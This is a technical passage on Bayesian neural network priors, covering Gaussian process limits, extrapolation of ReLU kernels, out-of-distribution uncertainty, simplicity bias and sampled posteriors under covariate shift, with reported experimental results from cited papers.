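Given the kernel, prediction takes only linear algebra. Let $\mathbf{K}$ be the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, $\mathbf{k}_*$ the vector of kernel values between the new input $x^*$ and the training inputs, $\mathbf{y}$ the labels and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The posterior for $f(x^*)$ is Gaussian, with mean and variance

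$$m(x^*)=\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

$$v(x^*)=K(x^*,x^*)-\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The labels $\mathbf{y}$ appear in the mean but not in the variance. So with a fixed kernel and noise level, an infinitely wide network has the same predictive variance whether it is trained on correct labels or random ones.

### One training point

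A single training point shows how the ReLU kernel extrapolates. With one hidden layer and no biases, the kernel is proportional to $\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert\,\kappa(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is now the ordinary angle between the two inputs. The factor $\kappa(\theta)$ falls from $1$ for inputs in the same direction to $1/\pi$ at a right angle and $0$ for opposite directions. Suppose the only training point is $x$, with a noiseless target of $1$. At a new input $x^*$, the posterior mean is $\kappa(\theta)\,\lVert x^*\rVert/\lVert x\rVert$, and the posterior variance is $1-\kappa(\theta)^2$ times the prior variance.

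The squared-exponential kernel, $\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2\ell^2)$, is a useful comparison. It is a standard choice for Gaussian processes and depends only on the distance between inputs. In the table, $x$ has length $1$ and the length scale $\ell$ is $1$.

| New input | ReLU: mean | ReLU: prior variance left | Squared-exponential: mean | Squared-exponential: prior variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
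| $2x$ | 2 | 0% | 0.61 | 63% |
| $10x$ | 10 | 0% | 0.00 | 100% |
| right angle, length 1 | 0.32 | 90% | 0.37 | 86% |
| right angle, length 10 | 3.2 | 90% | 0.00 | 100% |
| $-x$ | 0 | 100% | 0.14 | 98% |

The two models nearly agree at an input that is at a right angle to the training point and has the same length, but they disagree completely along the line through the training point. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by any positive $c$ multiplies its output by $c$, so every network of this kind satisfies $f(cx)=c\,f(x)$, whatever its weights. One observation at $x$ therefore determines the function along the whole ray, and the ReLU network predicts $c$ at $cx$ with no uncertainty.

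The prediction at $-x$ is the same as the prior. Every hidden unit that is active at $x$ outputs zero at $-x$, and vice versa, so the two outputs depend on separate sets of outgoing weights. With the squared-exponential kernel, predictions return to the prior far from the data in every direction.

The formula also covers features that are always zero in training, like the black corner pixels of MNIST. Suppose such a feature rises from zero to a value equal to the length of $x$, while the other features stay the same. The new input is at $45$ degrees to $x$ and about $1.41$ times as long. The predicted mean rises only from $1$ to $1.07$, but the variance rises from zero to 86% of the prior variance at $x$. This added uncertainty is appropriate, but the variance stays at zero when every feature increases a hundredfold.

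This complete certainty requires the biases to be exactly zero. A bias on the hidden units works like an extra input fixed at $1$. If the input is a single number and the bias has the same prior variance as the incoming weight, the training input $1$ becomes the vector $(1,1)$ and a distant input $c$ becomes $(c,1)$. The angle between them approaches $45$ degrees as $c$ grows, so about 43% of the prior variance remains at large $c$. Since the prior variance grows roughly as $c^2$, the network becomes very uncertain there.

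### Uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

People often want a Bayesian network to flag inputs unlike its training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) uses the infinite-width limit to test whether exact inference is enough for this. Earlier failures might have come from poor approximations of the posterior, but the posterior of a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise can be computed exactly.

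One experiment used 20 training points in the plane, drawn from a mixture of two Gaussians centred on $(-2,-2)$ and $(2,2)$, and treated the task as regression. With a squared-exponential kernel, the posterior standard deviation of the function values was low around the two clusters and high everywhere else. With the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network, the standard deviation did not follow this pattern, although the network fitted the training data well.

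The difference follows from the variance formula. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere, and each training point reduces it only nearby. The remaining variance is therefore roughly a constant minus an estimate of how densely the data cover the region. Under the ReLU kernel, the prior variance grows with the length of the input, and a training point's effect is not confined to nearby inputs because the covariances depend on angles as well as distances.

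D'Angelo and Henning used HMC to sample the posteriors of finite networks and check that they behave like infinitely wide ones. The uncertainty maps already resembled the infinite-width ones at moderate widths. In another test, the training data formed two concentric rings, and the ReLU networks failed to show high uncertainty in the empty centre or the gap between the rings. These experiments used two-dimensional inputs, where sampling is manageable and the results are easy to inspect.

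The squared-exponential kernel's advantage did not carry over to images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to distinguish two handwritten digits from 1,000 examples, then used pictures of clothing as unfamiliar inputs. A random clothing image received a higher uncertainty than a random test digit 99.5% of the time with a one-layer ReLU kernel, and between 89.3% and 99.0% of the time with squared-exponential kernels of different length scales. Straight-line distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity, and some clothing images were closer to the training digits than some test digits were. The ReLU kernel's success is hard to interpret because the inputs it was most certain about often looked little like digits.

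Their simplest argument doesn't involve a network. It uses a model containing only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. Once data from a small region show that $g$ is correct, the model has no uncertainty at any input, however far from the data. In the terms used earlier, the conditional prior has no spread. Bayesian inference gives high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs only if the prior contains many functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere.

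D'Angelo and Henning argue that this requirement can conflict with good generalisation. They fitted 35 noisy observations of a sine wave, all from a limited interval, first with a squared-exponential kernel and then with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029) and assigned a higher probability to the training data. But its predictions were confident even far outside the interval, so its uncertainty no longer indicated where the data had been. Prior knowledge improves generalisation by excluding functions, but disagreement among those functions would have shown that an input was unfamiliar.

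Whether this confidence is a fault depends on whether the prior knowledge is true. If the process is periodic everywhere, confident predictions outside the interval are correct. If it is periodic only within the interval, the prior is wrong outside it, and the training data can't reveal the mistake. Low uncertainty is therefore not reliable evidence that an input is similar to the training data, though this doesn't show that a prior should always be broad.

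### The same Gaussian prior in different architectures

The earlier example of two features that always agree shows how much the architecture matters. Suppose the only training example is the input $(1,1)$ with label $2$, without noise, and all weights have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance in each layer. The new input $(1,-1)$ is at a right angle to the training input and has the same length. Applying the kernel recursion without biases gives these predictions:

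| Architecture | Mean at $(1,-1)$ | Prior variance left |
|---|---|---|
| linear model | 0 | 100% |
| one hidden ReLU layer | 0.64 | 90% |
| two hidden ReLU layers | 0.99 | 76% |
| three hidden ReLU layers | 1.21 | 63% |
| ten hidden ReLU layers | 1.74 | 24% |

Adding a noise-free example at $(2,2)$ with label $4$, or at $(5,5)$ with label $10$, would not change any row. Here, a zero-centred Gaussian on each weight yields anything from complete ignorance to a fairly confident prediction close to the training label, even though such a prior may seem to favour no particular answer.

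Each additional ReLU layer makes inputs more correlated, and Lee and colleagues describe how the correlation between any two inputs approaches $1$ in very deep networks. Such a prior consists almost entirely of functions that give similar values to all inputs of the same length. With tanh units, the outcome depends on the balance between weight and bias variances. If the bias variance dominates, dissimilar inputs become alike as they pass through the layers, so each observation influences predictions for nearly all inputs. If the weight variance dominates, even similar inputs become dissimilar, and each observation influences predictions for very few other inputs. Lee and colleagues found that deep Gaussian processes classified images well only near the boundary between these regimes.

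The activation function can matter more than the weights' distribution. D'Angelo and Henning point out that a wide network with cosine units has a kernel close to the squared-exponential kernel, so it returns towards its prior, whereas a ReLU network with the same Gaussian weights extrapolates along rays. A network of radial basis functions, whose units respond to the distance from a centre, behaves like the cosine network near the origin. Farther out, its uncertainty fades because few units have centres there and the prior variance is small.

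The effect of a given weight variance depends on the width of the layer. If every outgoing weight in a layer of $H$ units has variance $1$ instead of $1/H$, widening the layer from 100 to 10,000 units multiplies the prior variance of the output by a hundred. D'Angelo and Henning compared the two scalings in the same network, again using HMC. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different.

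The kernel also depends on how the network's units are connected, so a Gaussian prior on the weights leads to different kernels in different architectures. The kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would leave the network's predictions unchanged. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones. Researchers have derived Gaussian process limits for convolutional, recurrent and attention-based networks, and *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (2020) cites work on each.

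### Finite width and learned features

Lee and colleagues describe exactly how the prior changes in real networks, whose layers have finite width. Given the values of the last hidden layer at all relevant inputs, the output is still exactly Gaussian, because it is a weighted sum with Gaussian weights. Its kernel is an average over that network's hidden units, so it differs between networks drawn from the prior. A finite network's prior is therefore a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels, and those kernels vary less as the layers widen.

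For one hidden layer of $H$ ReLU units without biases, the kernel's value at a single input varies between networks with a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{5/H}$, or about 32% with 50 units and 3% with 5,000. In a finite network, the data can shift probability towards kernels that explain the labels better, much as they updated the uncertain prior variance in the hierarchical example. In the infinite limit, only one kernel is possible, so the data cannot update it.

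In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) describe the same limit in terms of the weights. If the width grows while the number of training examples stays fixed, the hidden weights keep their prior distribution after training, and only the output weights change. The network therefore cannot learn features, meaning it cannot develop hidden units that respond to patterns relevant to its labels. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares this limit to "lazy" training, in which a very wide network's weights barely move from their starting values.

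How close ordinary networks come to the limit depends on the problem. Matthews and colleagues compared Gaussian processes with carefully sampled Bayesian networks that had three hidden layers of only 50 units each. The predictions agreed closely on five of six small datasets. The exception was a dataset on yacht-hull resistance, where the finite network predicted better. This dataset had six input features, the most of any in the comparison. In a separate comparison of priors, they found that deeper networks needed more units per layer to come equally close to their Gaussian process.

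Lee and colleagues compared infinite-width Gaussian processes with conventionally trained networks on larger image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best Gaussian process reached 55.7% accuracy with 45,000 training images, against 53.1% for the best fully connected network. Its uncertainty correlated strongly with its errors. But they rescaled every image vector to the same length and tested on images from the same source as the training data, so these results provide little evidence about extrapolation along rays or in other directions the training data don't cover.

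Recent theory studies networks in which the amount of data and the width grow together. Helias and colleagues show that, in a linear network with one hidden layer, the data only multiply the infinite-width kernel by a constant, to a first approximation. Without noise, this constant cancels from the predicted mean but not from the variance, so the network would extrapolate to the same mean as at infinite width, though with different confidence. In a more flexible treatment, which also covers nonlinear networks, the kernel changes shape to reflect the labels, and the predicted mean can change too.

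How much feature learning is possible depends on the amount of training data. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) reviews results for training sets proportional to the width, where feature learning is limited and the network remains equivalent to a well-tuned kernel method. It then analyses training sets proportional to the number of weights, where more substantial feature learning is possible. For a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the second case means about a million examples instead of a thousand.

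A different prior can also change the limit. According to *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025), an inverse-gamma prior on the variance of both the last layer and the noise leads to a Student-t process, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian process. All outputs then share an uncertain scale, so unexpectedly large labels also increase the uncertainty at new inputs.

Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, obtain feature learning even as the width $n$ goes to infinity. They divide the network's output by $\sqrt{n}$ and multiply the log-likelihood by $n$. This amounts to asking the original network to fit labels $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, which would be extremely unlikely under its prior. The posterior then concentrates on the function $h$ and kernel $\kappa$ that together minimise

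$$\tfrac12\sum_i\big(h(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\tfrac12\lVert h\rVert_\kappa^2+I(\kappa).$$

The first term is the error on the training labels. The second measures how improbable $h$ is under a Gaussian process with kernel $\kappa$, and the third measures how improbable $\kappa$ is under the weight prior. An unusual kernel increases the third term, but it can still lower the total if it makes the required function much more probable. Papagiannouli and colleagues show that the selected kernel differs from the standard one unless all the labels are zero.

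They tested this on a step function observed at six points between $-3$ and $2$. The adapted and fixed kernels gave similar predictions where the selected kernel stayed close to the standard one, but their predictions diverged as the test input moved away from the data. At $x=5$, the sampled posterior of a network with 128 hidden units had a mean of 1.94, compared with 1.88 under the usual scaling. Its standard deviation was 0.19, compared with 1.98, but most of that gap comes from dividing the output by $\sqrt{128}$, or about 11. The experiment supports the claim that learned kernels alter extrapolation, though the mean shifted only slightly at $x=5$.

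Feature learning cannot always determine how a function varies along input directions that the training data don't cover. Suppose two features are equal in every training example, and the prior gives their incoming weights the same distribution. Swapping the two features turns any function into another with the same prior probability and the same fit to the data. The exact posterior for $f(1,0)$ is therefore identical to the one for $f(0,1)$, at any width and with any amount of such data. A network drawn from the posterior may rely heavily on one feature, but it is just as likely to rely that heavily on the other.

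## Functions drawn from the prior before any training

Even if a network is too narrow for the Gaussian process formulas, one can draw random weights from the prior and examine the resulting function without training. Repeating this many times shows what the function-space prior looks like, and requires far less computation than sampling a posterior.

### Random weights on real photographs

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew functions from the prior of ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. They had found that Bayesian networks predicted better with a cold posterior, and they suspected that the prior was the cause. They drew every weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, ran the network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and averaged the predicted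 class probabilities over the images. In a typical draw, most of the probability went to the same few of the ten classes, whatever the image showed. The average over 100 draws was close to uniform.

They called this a poor prior. Someone who held it would expect, before seeing any labels, that nearly all the photographs belonged to a few classes. The near-uniform average does not justify the prior, because the prior treats the ten output units identically, so each class must receive 10% of the probability on every image when averaged over enough draws. The problem is the correlation between a single draw's predictions for different images.

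Other variances did not obviously help. He scaling, a common scheme that makes each weight's variance inversely proportional to the number of incoming connections, gave similar results, even with very small biases. Wenzel and colleagues had the same problem with a small network that they used to generate artificial data. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the network gave almost every input the same label. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the labels varied more but hardly depended on the input.

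### The reply from Wilson and Izmailov

Wilson and Izmailov reproduced the effect with a similar network and a prior variance of 10, but they attribute it to the scale of the outputs. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Large logits make the probabilities extreme. They prove that in a ReLU network without biases, changing the weight variances only multiplies the logits by a constant. In a three-layer network, doubling every weight's standard deviation multiplies the logits by 8. With two classes, logits that differ by 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and multiplying those logits by 8 raises the larger probability to 99.97%.

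With smaller prior variances, the random networks spread probability much more evenly over the classes. The researchers suggest a prior standard deviation of 0.24, which corresponds to a standard weight-decay setting.

However, the same proof shows that a smaller variance cannot change which class gets the highest logit. If a random network favours "frog" on most photographs, it still does after all the logits shrink, but with less confidence. Both groups plotted class probabilities averaged over a dataset, which can't reveal this because they look the same for a network that is unsure about every image as for one that confidently sorts the images into ten equal groups. The proof doesn't cover the shortcuts and normalisation in a ResNet, so it is only a guide to how ResNets behave.

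Wilson and Izmailov also found that, with a prior variance of 1, the logits for the same class on two different photographs had an average correlation of about 0.9 across draws, which helps to explain the concentration. If the logits are roughly Gaussian, 90% of their variance is common to all the photographs and 10% is specific to each. With two classes, a random network would then put about 90% of photographs in the same class on average. A linear model's correlation was 0.82, which would still put 86% in one class, so much of the similarity comes from the photographs themselves.

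Biases explain why very small variances also cause trouble. Suppose all weights and biases in a three-layer ReLU network have standard deviation $0.05$. By Wilson and Izmailov's formula, this prior is equivalent, apart from the scale of the output, to one where the weights have standard deviation $1$ and the biases have standard deviations of $1$, $20$ and $400$ in successive layers. The final bias, which is the same for every input, dominates the output.

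### Vague weights and structured functions

*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2019) argues that a vague prior placed directly on functions would be disastrous, because its draws would be white noise, with unrelated values at neighbouring inputs. A vague prior on the weights of a convolutional network avoids this because the architecture makes the outputs for related images similar.

To support this, Wilson and Izmailov drew 100 sets of weights for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and compared its logits on MNIST digits. At every prior variance they tried, the logits were more correlated for two images of the same digit than for images of different digits. They also cite an experiment in which passing CIFAR-10 images through an untrained convolutional network raised the accuracy of a simple kernel classifier from 54% to 71%.

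They then corrupted 100 CIFAR-10 photographs in 17 ways. For every corruption except fog, snow, brightness and colour saturation, the logits from a random ResNet stayed more strongly correlated with those for the original photographs than they did with a linear model or a squared-exponential kernel. With added Gaussian noise, the ResNet's correlation often stayed close to 1 at every intensity. So even before training, this prior contains some useful assumptions about which changes to an image matter.

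To test how long the effect of the poor scale lasts, Wilson and Izmailov started from the prior with variance 10 and sampled the posterior after 10, 100 and 1,000 training images. The extreme preference for one class quickly disappeared from the average predictions on the test set. A few labels from different classes are enough to rule out a function that gives every photograph the same label, so a prior whose individual draws look absurd can still lead to reasonable predictions for inputs near the data.

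The CIFAR-10 result does not address inputs that the data never constrain, because the test images come from the same source as the training images. For example, the weights on MNIST's black corner pixels would keep their prior variance of 10 even after the data had corrected the function's scale on ordinary digits.

Wilson and Izmailov distinguish the scale of the prior from the correlations it creates between outputs at different inputs, and they expect the correlations to affect predictions even with very large datasets. This agrees with the identity for the conditional prior. Their reply therefore weakens the complaint about the variance of the weights but makes the correlations more important. Evidence that two pictures of a seven have correlated outputs is reassuring for digit recognition, but it doesn't show what the network predicts when two features that always agreed in training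 disagree.

### Counting simple functions

With few enough possible inputs, one can identify each random function exactly and count how often it appears. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. There are $2^7=128$ possible inputs, so a function is a list of 128 zeros and ones. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, such lists.

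They measured the complexity of each list with a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, the kind used to compress files. It reads the list from left to right and counts the distinct patterns it has to store, so a repetitive list gets a low score. The score is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the list.

In samples of up to 10 billion weight settings, all the common functions had low complexity. The frequencies closely followed a rule in which the $r$-th most common function has probability

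$$P(r)\approx\frac{1}{r\,\ln 2^{128}}\approx\frac{1}{89\,r}.$$

The most common function then has a probability of about 1%, compared with $3\times10^{-39}$ if all functions were equally likely. Extending the rule to every function gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because 10 billion draws can cover only about ten orders of magnitude. Gaussian and uniform weight distributions with several different variances gave almost the same curve.

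For a larger test, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew weights for a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how it labeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured complexity with the critical sample ratio, the fraction of images that lie close to a boundary between predicted classes. Labelings with a lower ratio were more probable under the prior, according to a Gaussian process approximation.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, asked how strong this bias must be to help with unseen inputs. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has prior probability proportional to $2^{-aK}$, their total probability is proportional to

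$$2^K\times 2^{-aK}=2^{(1-a)K}.$$

When $a=1$, every level of complexity gets the same total probability. When $a=0.9$, the functions of complexity 120 together get about a thousand times as much probability as those of complexity 20, even though each simple function is far more probable than each complex one.

Mingard and colleagues varied the bias toward simple functions by increasing the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8 in a ten-layer tanh network on the same seven inputs. At a standard deviation of 1, the prior was spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. At 8, they estimate that the simplest functions were still $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but each had a probability of only about $3\times10^{-14}$, and nearly all the prior probability went to complex functions.

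They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit any such training set perfectly. Because they all fit equally well, the exact posterior over them is the prior, rescaled. For simple target functions, the networks with the weaker bias made many more errors on the unseen inputs than those with the stronger bias. For very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly. A learner that chose uniformly among the functions that fit did no better than chance.

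This is direct evidence that changing only the width of the weight distribution can change predictions where there are no labels. The networks learned by a variant of stochastic gradient descent rather than by posterior sampling, but Mingard and colleagues' approximate Bayesian calculation predicted the complexity of the learned functions well. Fully connected networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also had larger test errors when the weight distribution was wider.

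### How the activation function changes the bias

The contrast between ReLU and tanh networks suggests that simplicity is not a property of neural networks in general. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compared many architectures by evaluating random networks on a regular grid of points, with each input between −1 and 1. Most comparisons used two inputs, so they could display each function as a greyscale picture.

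Three measures of a function's complexity were closely correlated. The first breaks the function into waves and takes their average frequency, weighted by how much each wave contributes. The second breaks it into polynomials and takes their average order, weighted in the same way. The third is the Lempel-Ziv score.

| Feature of the random network | Effect on complexity |
|---|---|
| wider layers | none |
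| larger weights or more layers, with ReLU units | almost none |
| larger weights or more layers, with tanh, Gaussian or sine units | large increase |
| layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer | removes the effect of weight size |
| residual connections, the shortcuts used in a ResNet | reduces complexity to some of the lowest levels |
| multiplying units' values together, as attention layers do | increase |

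Teney and colleagues also built a network of sine units with fixed, evenly spread frequencies. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise, and it was practically useless after training. This supports Wilson's argument about architecture, since random weights gave structured functions in one network and noise in another. It also means the claim needs checking for each architecture.

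The complexity of functions drawn from the prior helped to predict how trained networks behaved. In one task, networks had to classify lists of integers by their sum in modular arithmetic, where counting restarts from zero after a fixed number. ReLU networks fitted the training examples perfectly in all three versions of the task but generalised only in the version whose answers changed most slowly. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a multiplier in front of each activation.

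A second task paired handwritten digits with a coloured band, and both indicated the label during training. Networks whose random functions were simple relied more on the colour, while those with intermediate complexity relied more on the digit. A bias towards simple functions can therefore favour the wrong cue, so *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes the bias as effective on average.

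### Untrained transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have similar biases before training. Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2 random weights and one random token (a word or piece of a word), then had it generate 100 more by always choosing the most probable next token. The average Lempel-Ziv complexity of 1,000 sequences was relatively low. Replacing the standard activation function with tanh or sine raised this average, and replacing it with ReLU lowered it.

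*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) examines how the output of small, untrained versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 depends on the input. It feeds them 10,000 random sequences and records the token each network ranks first for each sequence. The most common token appeared 58.5 times as often as in a random baseline. This effect is similar to the ResNet result but much weaker. If the baseline were uniform over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that token would still rank first on only about 0.1% of sequences.

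Evidence from trained transformers supports the same conclusion, though it reflects both the prior and training. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews findings that transformers tend to learn functions with low sensitivity, whose outputs rarely change when the input changes slightly, and that their bias towards simplicity is stronger than that of LSTMs, an older kind of sequence network. It also cites work that tested transformers on inputs longer than any in training and found that they had learned the shortest program that fitted the data in RASP, a programming language modelled on transformer operations. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), other recent work has constructed noisy datasets that transformers fail to learn because their bias towards simplicity is so strong.

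It is uncertain how much of this comes from the prior. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats as a separate question whether a simplicity bias at random initialisation is still visible after training. Teney and colleagues found that an architecture biased towards simplicity didn't reach complex solutions when training started from a complex function. In that experiment, the architecture mattered more than the particular starting weights.

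### Simple on which inputs?

All these measurements depend on a chosen set of inputs. Mingard and colleagues define a function on MNIST by its labels on the training and test images alone, and Teney and colleagues use a grid that runs from −1 to 1. On that interval, $10\tanh(x/10)$ stays within $0.004$ of $x$, so the two functions would get almost the same complexity score. A tanh network can easily represent the first and a ReLU network the second, but at $x=100$ the first is about $10$ and the second is $100$.

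*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) makes the related point that generalisation depends on the inputs used for evaluation as well as on the training set. In the experiment with seven binary features, the 64 unseen inputs were scattered among the training inputs, and a simple pattern in the training labels could extend to the unseen inputs. If the training set instead consists of the 64 inputs whose first and last features are equal, the same number of functions fit the data, but the data contain no examples in which those two features differ.

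Suppose both features always equal the label in the training data. "Copy the first feature" and "copy the last feature" are then both simple functions that fit the data equally well. Their Lempel-Ziv scores may differ, because with the inputs in the usual order the first function outputs 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, while the second alternates between zero and one. But listing the inputs in another order swaps the two patterns. By the swapping argument given earlier, a fully connected network whose prior treats the two features alike gives both functions the same probability, however strong its bias towards simplicity. A simplicity prior over goals would likewise fail to favour the intended goal over an equally simple rival.

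## Sampled and approximate posteriors on shifted inputs

Random draws from the prior show which functions are likely before training. Measuring how much the prior still influences the network after training requires samples from the posterior, which take an enormous amount of computation for a network of realistic size. Most researchers therefore use approximations that need less computation. Their predictions can be close to those from careful sampling on ordinary test data but quite different on unfamiliar inputs.

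### Sampling the posterior of an image network

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose valleys are weight settings with high posterior density. It gives the particle a random push, simulates its motion in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point with a rule that corrects for the error from finite steps. Every step needs a gradient over the whole training set.

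In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran this method for a ResNet-20 on 40,960 CIFAR-10 photographs, using 512 TPUs (Google's processors for machine learning). Each weight had a Gaussian prior with variance 1/5. They made each trajectory $\pi/2$ times as long as the prior's standard deviation, because a particle moving under the prior alone would then reach an independent sample. Each sample took 70,248 steps of size $0.00001$. They ran three separate chains and kept 720 samples in total, after discarding the first 50 from each chain. The computation equalled about 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for an ordinary network.

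This trajectory length only makes sense if the prior largely sets the scale of the posterior, and for most weights the standard deviation across samples was indeed close to the prior's. The data could still have constrained many of these weights jointly. If the data fix only the sum of 100 independent weights, for example, each weight keeps 99% of its prior variance, although the sum has none.

### Accuracy on ordinary and corrupted photographs

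Izmailov and colleagues tested the samples on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same images with corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. The 16 corruptions, each applied at five intensities, are an example of *covariate shift*, where the inputs change between training and use but the correct answer for each input stays the same. The last column below gives the percentage of corrupted images on which a method and HMC chose the same class.

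| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 86.0% (between chains) |
| single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 72.0% |
| ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
| mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 75.5% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| SGHMC with a cyclical step size | 89.6% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

SGLD and SGHMC estimate each gradient from a small batch of data and skip the accept-or-reject step, so they sample from a distorted version of the posterior.

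On ordinary images, HMC was six points more accurate than a single network and one point more accurate than the ensemble. On corrupted images, it was no more accurate than the single network and six points less accurate than the ensemble. At high corruption intensities, the single network was clearly better than HMC. The two SGHMC variants that matched HMC most closely on corrupted images were less accurate there than plain SGLD. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that a Bayesian method's good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that it approximates the posterior poorly.

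They also tested whether low confidence identifies unfamiliar images. Their score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives lower confidence than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Source of unfamiliar images | HMC | Ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, photographs in other classes | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

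ODIN and the Mahalanobis method are specialised detectors. HMC was slightly better than the ensemble on both tests, but it still ranked about one pair in eight in the wrong order when the unfamiliar images were house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles.

### How well the chains agree

Nobody can prove that a sampler has converged on a posterior this complicated. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. On ordinary test images, the two were similar enough to suggest convergence for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, though some individual weights differed greatly between chains.

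Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, analysed the same samples on corrupted images. All three chains predicted the same class for 90% of ordinary test images, but for fewer than 60% under some corruptions. To check whether the disagreement came only from having few samples, they resampled one real chain to build artificial chains, whose predictions agreed more than 94% of the time on every dataset. The accuracy of the real chains differed by up to 8% on certain corruptions, and one chain was less robust than the other two on all of them.

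So each chain had probably explored a different part of the posterior, and the differences showed up mainly on inputs unlike the training data. Small gaps in accuracy on corrupted images, such as the 0.1 points between HMC and the single network, are therefore uninformative. Differences between chains are a less convincing explanation for larger gaps. The main argument for why HMC does badly on corrupted images is a proof about the exact posterior, so it doesn't depend on any sampler.

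### Three prior families on film reviews

In another experiment, Izmailov and colleagues tested different priors on the same network, which classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 0.866 with a Gaussian prior, 0.863 with a mixture of two Gaussians, and 0.869 with a logistic prior, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Changing the variance of a Gaussian prior over a wide range also made little difference, on both reviews and photographs. They conclude that the architecture affects the prior over functions more than the weight prior does.

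This experiment measured the prior's influence mostly where the data were informative, because the test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews. Similarly, the four priors for the earlier two-feature model gave different predictions only when the features disagreed. This may be partly why the result appears to contradict the claim that predictions depend on the prior. The three families of priors were also very similar, since each makes the weights independent and centres them on zero.

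### The dead-pixel lemma

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, the follow-up by Izmailov and colleagues, explains the poor results on corrupted images. Its first example is pixelation, which redraws a photograph in coarse blocks. At the highest intensity, people can still recognise the pictures easily, but the Bayesian ResNet-20 classified 44% of them correctly and the MAP solution 69%.

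Izmailov and colleagues used a smaller convolutional network to check whether a Bayesian network that is unsure about damaged photographs, as it arguably should be, gives better probabilities than a more accurate but overconfident network. On average, the Bayesian network assigned higher probability to the correct labels than the MAP solution did, but it was much worse than an ensemble under heavy corruption. For pixelation and one kind of noise at the highest intensity, it was also worse than the MAP solution.

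Their explanation starts from the black corner pixels of MNIST, whose weights keep their prior distribution after training. To prove this, let $u$ be one such weight and let $r$ stand for all the other weights. The likelihood doesn't depend on $u$, and the prior treats $u$ as independent of $r$. Then

$$p(u,r\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid r)\,p(r)\,p(u)}{p(D)}=p(r\mid D)\,p(u).$$

Learning about the other weights therefore gives no information about $u$. The MAP solution maximises the product by maximising each factor separately, so it sets $u$ to zero, the peak of its prior.

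Sampling and MAP training give such different results because the peak of a high-dimensional distribution is far from a typical sample. Suppose 100 pixels are black in every training image and each connects to 256 units. The training data don't constrain these 25,600 weights, each of which has a prior variance of $1/100$. Their squares sum to zero at the MAP solution, but to about 256, give or take 2, in a posterior sample. The density is about $e^{12{,}800}$ times higher at the peak, but so many more settings have a sum near 256 that a sampler never comes close to the peak.

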